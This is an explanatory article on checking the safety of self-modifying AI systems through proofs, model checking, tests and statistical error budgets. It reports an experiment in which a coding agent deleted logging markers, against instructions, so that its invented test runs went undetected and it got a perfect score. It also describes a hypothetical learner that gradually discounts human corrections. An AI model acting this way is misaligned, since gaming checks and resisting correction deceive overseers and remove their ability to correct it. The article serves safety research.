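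Suppose the water tank holds 100 litres and the household draws between 0 and 10 litres an hour. The levels fall into four classes, and a proposed program adds water once an hour according to the class:

| Class | Level now (litres) | Program adds | Level an hour later | Possible next classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 40 | 30 | 20 to 70 | Low, Middle |
| Middle | over 40, up to 70 | 20 | over 50, up to 90 | Middle, High |
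| High | over 70, up to 100 | 0 | over 60, up to 100 | Middle, High |
| Overflow | over 100 | | | |

No arrow leads from the first three classes to Overflow, so a tank that starts in any of them will never overflow under this program. The check takes three lines of arithmetic and covers every possible level, pattern of use and number of hours.

The method also rejects some safe programs. Suppose the house is empty, so nobody draws water, and a program adds 30 litres in Low, 35 in Middle and none in High. An empty tank would go from 0 to 30, 60 and 95 litres and stay there. But Middle includes 70 litres, and 70 + 35 is 105, so the diagram has an arrow to Overflow and the machine rejects the program. The machine can then propose adding 30 litres in Middle instead of looking for a finer division into classes. With that change, the tank can reach at most 100 litres from Middle, so the new program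 is proved safe. It fills the tank to 90 litres instead of 95, which is a small loss.

Steinhardt also suggested a more general version that requires a proof of safety for every modification. This would exclude changes that are safe but can't be proved safe, which he did not consider a great loss. He complained that the case for studying Löb's theorem was abstract and that the concrete examples he knew from verification work supported the opposite conclusion.

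### Successors that nobody can inspect

Fallenstein agreed that undecidability does not make program analysis impossible, and said that people who think it does are misinformed. MIRI's research had also started by requiring a proof for each modification. Fallenstein disagreed about which modifications a machine would need to prove safe.

Fallenstein described a chain in which one AI builds a second, which builds a third, and so on up to the millionth. The millionth may use design principles that neither people nor the first AI understand. People deciding whether to run the first AI can't analyse the millionth's code, so they need a general argument that the millionth is safe because the one before it builds only safe successors, which is true because its own predecessor built only safe successors, and so on. The first AI needs the same kind of argument about its descendants, but Löb's theorem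 blocks the direct version.

The tank method doesn't need this argument, because the machine analyses each new program directly. If the second version proposes a third, the machine draws up another table. This works as long as each version can analyse its successor in enough detail and the analysis stays the same. Fallenstein was thinking of systems that explore the world and build new hardware from what they find. Standard methods can prove that a loop ends by showing that a counter falls by one on each pass, but Fallenstein saw no obvious way to extend them to such a system's distant descendants.

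Steinhardt replied that humans seem to reason without running into Löb's theorem, so some other kind of reasoning might be both flexible and safe. Fallenstein doubted that ordinary human reasoning was reliable enough, and asked Steinhardt to imagine himself as a computer emulation that had to judge billions of small changes to its own mind. Steinhardt's method is the better fit for a pool controller, whose successors will still only run pumps. Fallenstein's worry applies to machines whose successors are meant to do things their predecessors could not work out.

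### Programs that carry their own proofs

Proof-carrying code, which the travel agent's Airlock builds on, is a practical form of Steinhardt's more general suggestion. The sender supplies a proof and notes along with the program. The recipient's software uses the notes to work out which statements would guarantee the program's safety, then checks that the proof establishes them.

Suppose the new version of the tank controller contains this instruction: "while the level is at most 90 litres, add 5 litres". The tank starts at 60. The sender adds a note that the level is at most 95 whenever the instruction repeats. The recipient's software turns the program and the note into three statements:

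1. 60 is at most 95.
2. If the level is at most 95 and also at most 90, it is still at most 95 after adding 5 litres.
3. If the level is at most 95, it is at most 100.

All three are easy to prove, and together they show that the tank never overflows, no matter how often the instruction repeats. The recipient doesn't have to trust the note. If the note gave the limit as 80 litres, the second statement would be that adding 5 litres to 80 leaves at most 80, which can't be proved.

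When a machine rewrites itself, the old version is the recipient that checks the proof, and the new version is the program being checked. Gumbau Mezquita notes that the machine cannot make a safe change if the proof is too complicated for the checker, and that it has to pause after each change until the check is complete.

### Checking again after every lesson

*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011) describes how to keep checking a machine that learns while it works. The design, first published in 2000, gives each agent a plan written as a finite automaton, a diagram of states with arrows between them. A program called a model checker searches all the states the plan can reach and reports whether a required property holds, with a counterexample if it doesn't. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not harm a human. Gordon considers this rule too general to check directly,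 so the designer has to replace it with specific properties, such as "never delete a user's file".

The agent begins with a verified plan and changes it as it learns. After each change, the model checker runs again. If the property fails, the agent uses the counterexample to choose another change or repair the plan. The paper leaves repair methods to future research.

Model checking can be slow when several agents work together. A change to one agent's plan can break a property of the whole group, so the model checker has to examine the combined plan. Gordon's example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. One rover is either collecting or delivering samples, the other is either receiving or delivering, and the lander is transmitting, pausing or receiving. Their combined plan has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states. Ten more rovers with two states each would raise this to 12,288.

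Gordon reduces the work in two ways. Some kinds of learning provably preserve certain properties, so the agent doesn't need to recheck them. In the tank diagram, for example, deleting an arrow can never create a new path to Overflow, although adding one can. For other kinds of learning, Gordon's algorithms recheck only the parts of the plan that the change might affect. One of these algorithms was up to half a billion times faster than checking everything again.

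A case from 1991 shows why a change that looks helpful should be checked for its effects on the whole system. When New York's electric utilities could not meet demand, the telephone company AT&T put its own generators on the local grid. This caused an overload that cut AT&T's own power. The failure spread through the national communications network to air traffic control and stopped air travel across the country. People made that change, but Gordon expected machines to make more such decisions in future.

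These agents can change their plans but not the model checker, so they never have to trust a successor's reasoning. The method needs plans written as diagrams small enough to search. A neural network with billions of parameters isn't a diagram of this kind, and most recent work on self-modification has used tests instead.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. Their machine is a coding agent, a language model with tools for reading and editing programs. The agent can rewrite the Python code that determines how it uses the language model, but the model itself stays fixed.

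The process starts with one simple agent. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. That agent studies the logs of its past attempts, suggests an improvement and edits a copy of its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks, first on ten and then on more if it does well. The new agent joins the archive if its code runs and it can still edit programs, even if it scores lower than its parent.

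After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a subset of SWE-bench, which tests AI agents on real software problems. The first agent had solved 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to edit parts of a file instead of replacing the whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. These improvements also helped when Zhang and colleagues switched to a different language model.

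The best agent on SWE-bench descended from two agents that had scored lower than their parents. A filter that accepted only proven improvements would have rejected those two. Keeping lower-scoring agents is useful when every agent runs in a closed test environment, as these did, but it is less suitable for a machine that is already in charge of a pool.

The Polyglot results also show how selection can inflate a score. When a system tries many agents and keeps the one with the highest score, that score is usually due partly to luck. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but 30.7% on the full set. The first agent scored about 14% on both, so the 50 tasks were probably not much easier than the rest.

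### An agent that removed the evidence

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in its language model. In very long conversations, the model sometimes made up a test run with successful results instead of running the tests. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to the log whenever it used a tool. The scoring program, which gave a maximum score of 2, counted any copy of those markers in the model's ordinary text as a fake.

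One agent scored 1.67 by partly fixing the problem. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but the model still invented test runs. This agent had deleted the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the scoring program could no longer detect the invented runs. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring program from the agents, and report that this sort of cheating happened more often when they didn't hide it.

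The agent could cheat without changing the scoring program, because the program relied on markers that the agent's own code produced. If the system had chosen a single successor by score, it would have picked the agent that cheated over the one that made real progress.

Even an honest test covers only the cases it includes. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a sequence of programs in which version t behaves correctly on inputs 0 to t and wrongly on every later input. If the tests at stage t use only inputs 0 to t, every version passes despite being unsafe. He doesn't think this is likely to happen by accident. He extends the argument to every practical checker, but it applies only to checkers that judge a program by a finite sample of its behaviour. A proof about the code can cover all inputs, as the table for the tank covers every water level.

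### A million small risks

Suppose a machine's test wrongly accepts a bad change with a probability of one in a million. If the machine makes a million changes and the errors are independent, the chance that it makes no errors is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

so there is about a 63% chance of at least one. Over the billions of changes in Fallenstein's example, the machine should expect thousands of errors. If a single bad change can disable later checks, a small risk per change is not enough.

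The designers can instead set a limit on the total risk and allow less of it to each new attempt. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, apply this to self-modification. If the total allowance is δ, one of their schedules gives attempt k an allowance of

δ / [k(k + 1)]

With δ at 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Each fraction 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so the first n fractions add up to 1 − 1/(n + 1), and the total stays below δ however many attempts there are. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it also stays below δ, whether or not the errors are independent.

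The machine first picks a promising change using one set of data, then freezes the new version and compares it with the old one on fresh data. In one test, Wu and colleagues trained a program to recognise images and compared each new version with the old one on 25,000 randomly drawn images. The first new version corrected 3,941 of the old version's errors and introduced 954 new ones. If it were no better than the old version, this result would be as unlikely as getting at least 3,941 heads in 4,895 tosses of a fair coin, so the system accepted the change. The second proposal had looked slightly better in development, but in the comparison it corrected 401 errors and introduced 405, so the system rejected it.

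Much of the benefit may come from using fresh data rather than from shrinking the allowance. In another experiment, a program repeatedly adjusted a method for calculating integrals. When it accepted any change that looked good on eight examples, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that didn't improve the method. Confirming each change on fresh examples eliminated these errors in all 2,000 runs, but took about nine times as many evaluations. An ordinary 5% test for each change did equally well with fewer evaluations. In simulations with random noise, the shrinking allowance reduced the share of runs with an error from 3–4% to 0.2% or less. But nearly all the errors it prevented were changes that made no difference, and it also rejected more of the useful changes.

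A smaller allowance requires more evidence, but the increase is slow. By Wu and colleagues' formula for one simple test, about 236,000 comparisons are enough for a 90% chance of accepting a one-point improvement on the first attempt, and about 994,000 on the millionth. If there is a limit to how strong the evidence from any one attempt can be, the allowance eventually becomes too small for any result to meet, and the machine will almost certainly stop accepting changes.

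The test also has to require an improvement. Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 study of medical software updates by Feng, Emerson and Simon, which examined a problem called bio-creep, where small losses add up because each update is allowed to be slightly worse than the last. A hundred updates that each lose half a percent would leave about 61% of the original performance.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds this method into a larger system for coding agents, which logs every decision with the share of the allowance it used. In single runs on 52 software tasks, the system raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. But Sengupta left the statistical check on changes to the agent's surrounding code out of these runs because it took too long, so the results are not evidence about that check. Sengupta also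 leaves open whether the guarantees hold when an agent's own changes affect the data it learns from and is judged on.

### One flaw behind every check

The 63% figure assumes that every change brings a new, separate risk. Suppose instead that the only risk is a one-in-a-million chance that the checker has a fault that lets bad changes through. Any single change is still as risky as before, but the chance of at least one error in a million changes is now at most one in a million, because every error would come from the same fault. If the checker does have the fault, the machine could accept every bad change that its proposer suggests.

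According to the online post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a proof is as strong as its axioms, and if the axioms are true, its steps add no significant independent risk of error. This is a good reason to prefer proofs for a long series of changes. But every change relies on the same axioms, the same checker and the same formal statement of safety, so a mistake in any of them affects the whole series.

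The shrinking allowance also fails to protect against a shared flaw. Wu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't require attempts to be independent, but it does require each test to keep to its stated error rate. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the scoring program gives full marks to agents that delete its markers. The total risk can then be as high as 1% plus δ, however small the designers make δ. Fresh data would not reveal the problem, because an agent that has deleted the markers gets full marks on new tasks as well, so more data would only strengthen the statistical evidence for accepting it.

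For this reason, Wu and colleagues put the scoring program, the fresh data and the record of the allowance in a protected layer that the machine cannot change. They acknowledge that this doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. Their guarantee also covers only average performance. A new pool program could keep the water cleaner on ordinary days but add 50 kg of chlorine once every 10,000 days. If its average score is higher, the test correctly counts it as an improvement, and the machine installs it.

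### Tests on current AI systems

In 2026, AI models write much of the code at the companies that develop them, so they help make the changes that produce their successors. Developers check the results mainly by looking at behaviour. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) say that training methods, controls and monitoring during use, and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) are all necessary, but that they mostly certify what the system does now. In Gumbau Mezquita's simplified picture of current practice, a developer certifies a system with 99.9% confidence, allows one change, and then certifies it again. If each certificate has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error reaches 63% after a thousand changes.

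Wang and colleagues are especially concerned about systems that pass every test while becoming harder to correct. They describe a learner that responds both to rewards for completing tasks and to corrections from people. It gives less and less weight to the corrections through a series of changes to itself. Its performance may even improve, since it still learns from the rewards, and tests of its current behaviour show nothing wrong. The problem appears only when somebody's correction has almost no effect. To detect this earlier, Wang and colleagues propose giving the system a small batch of corrections after a change and measuring how much it learns from them.
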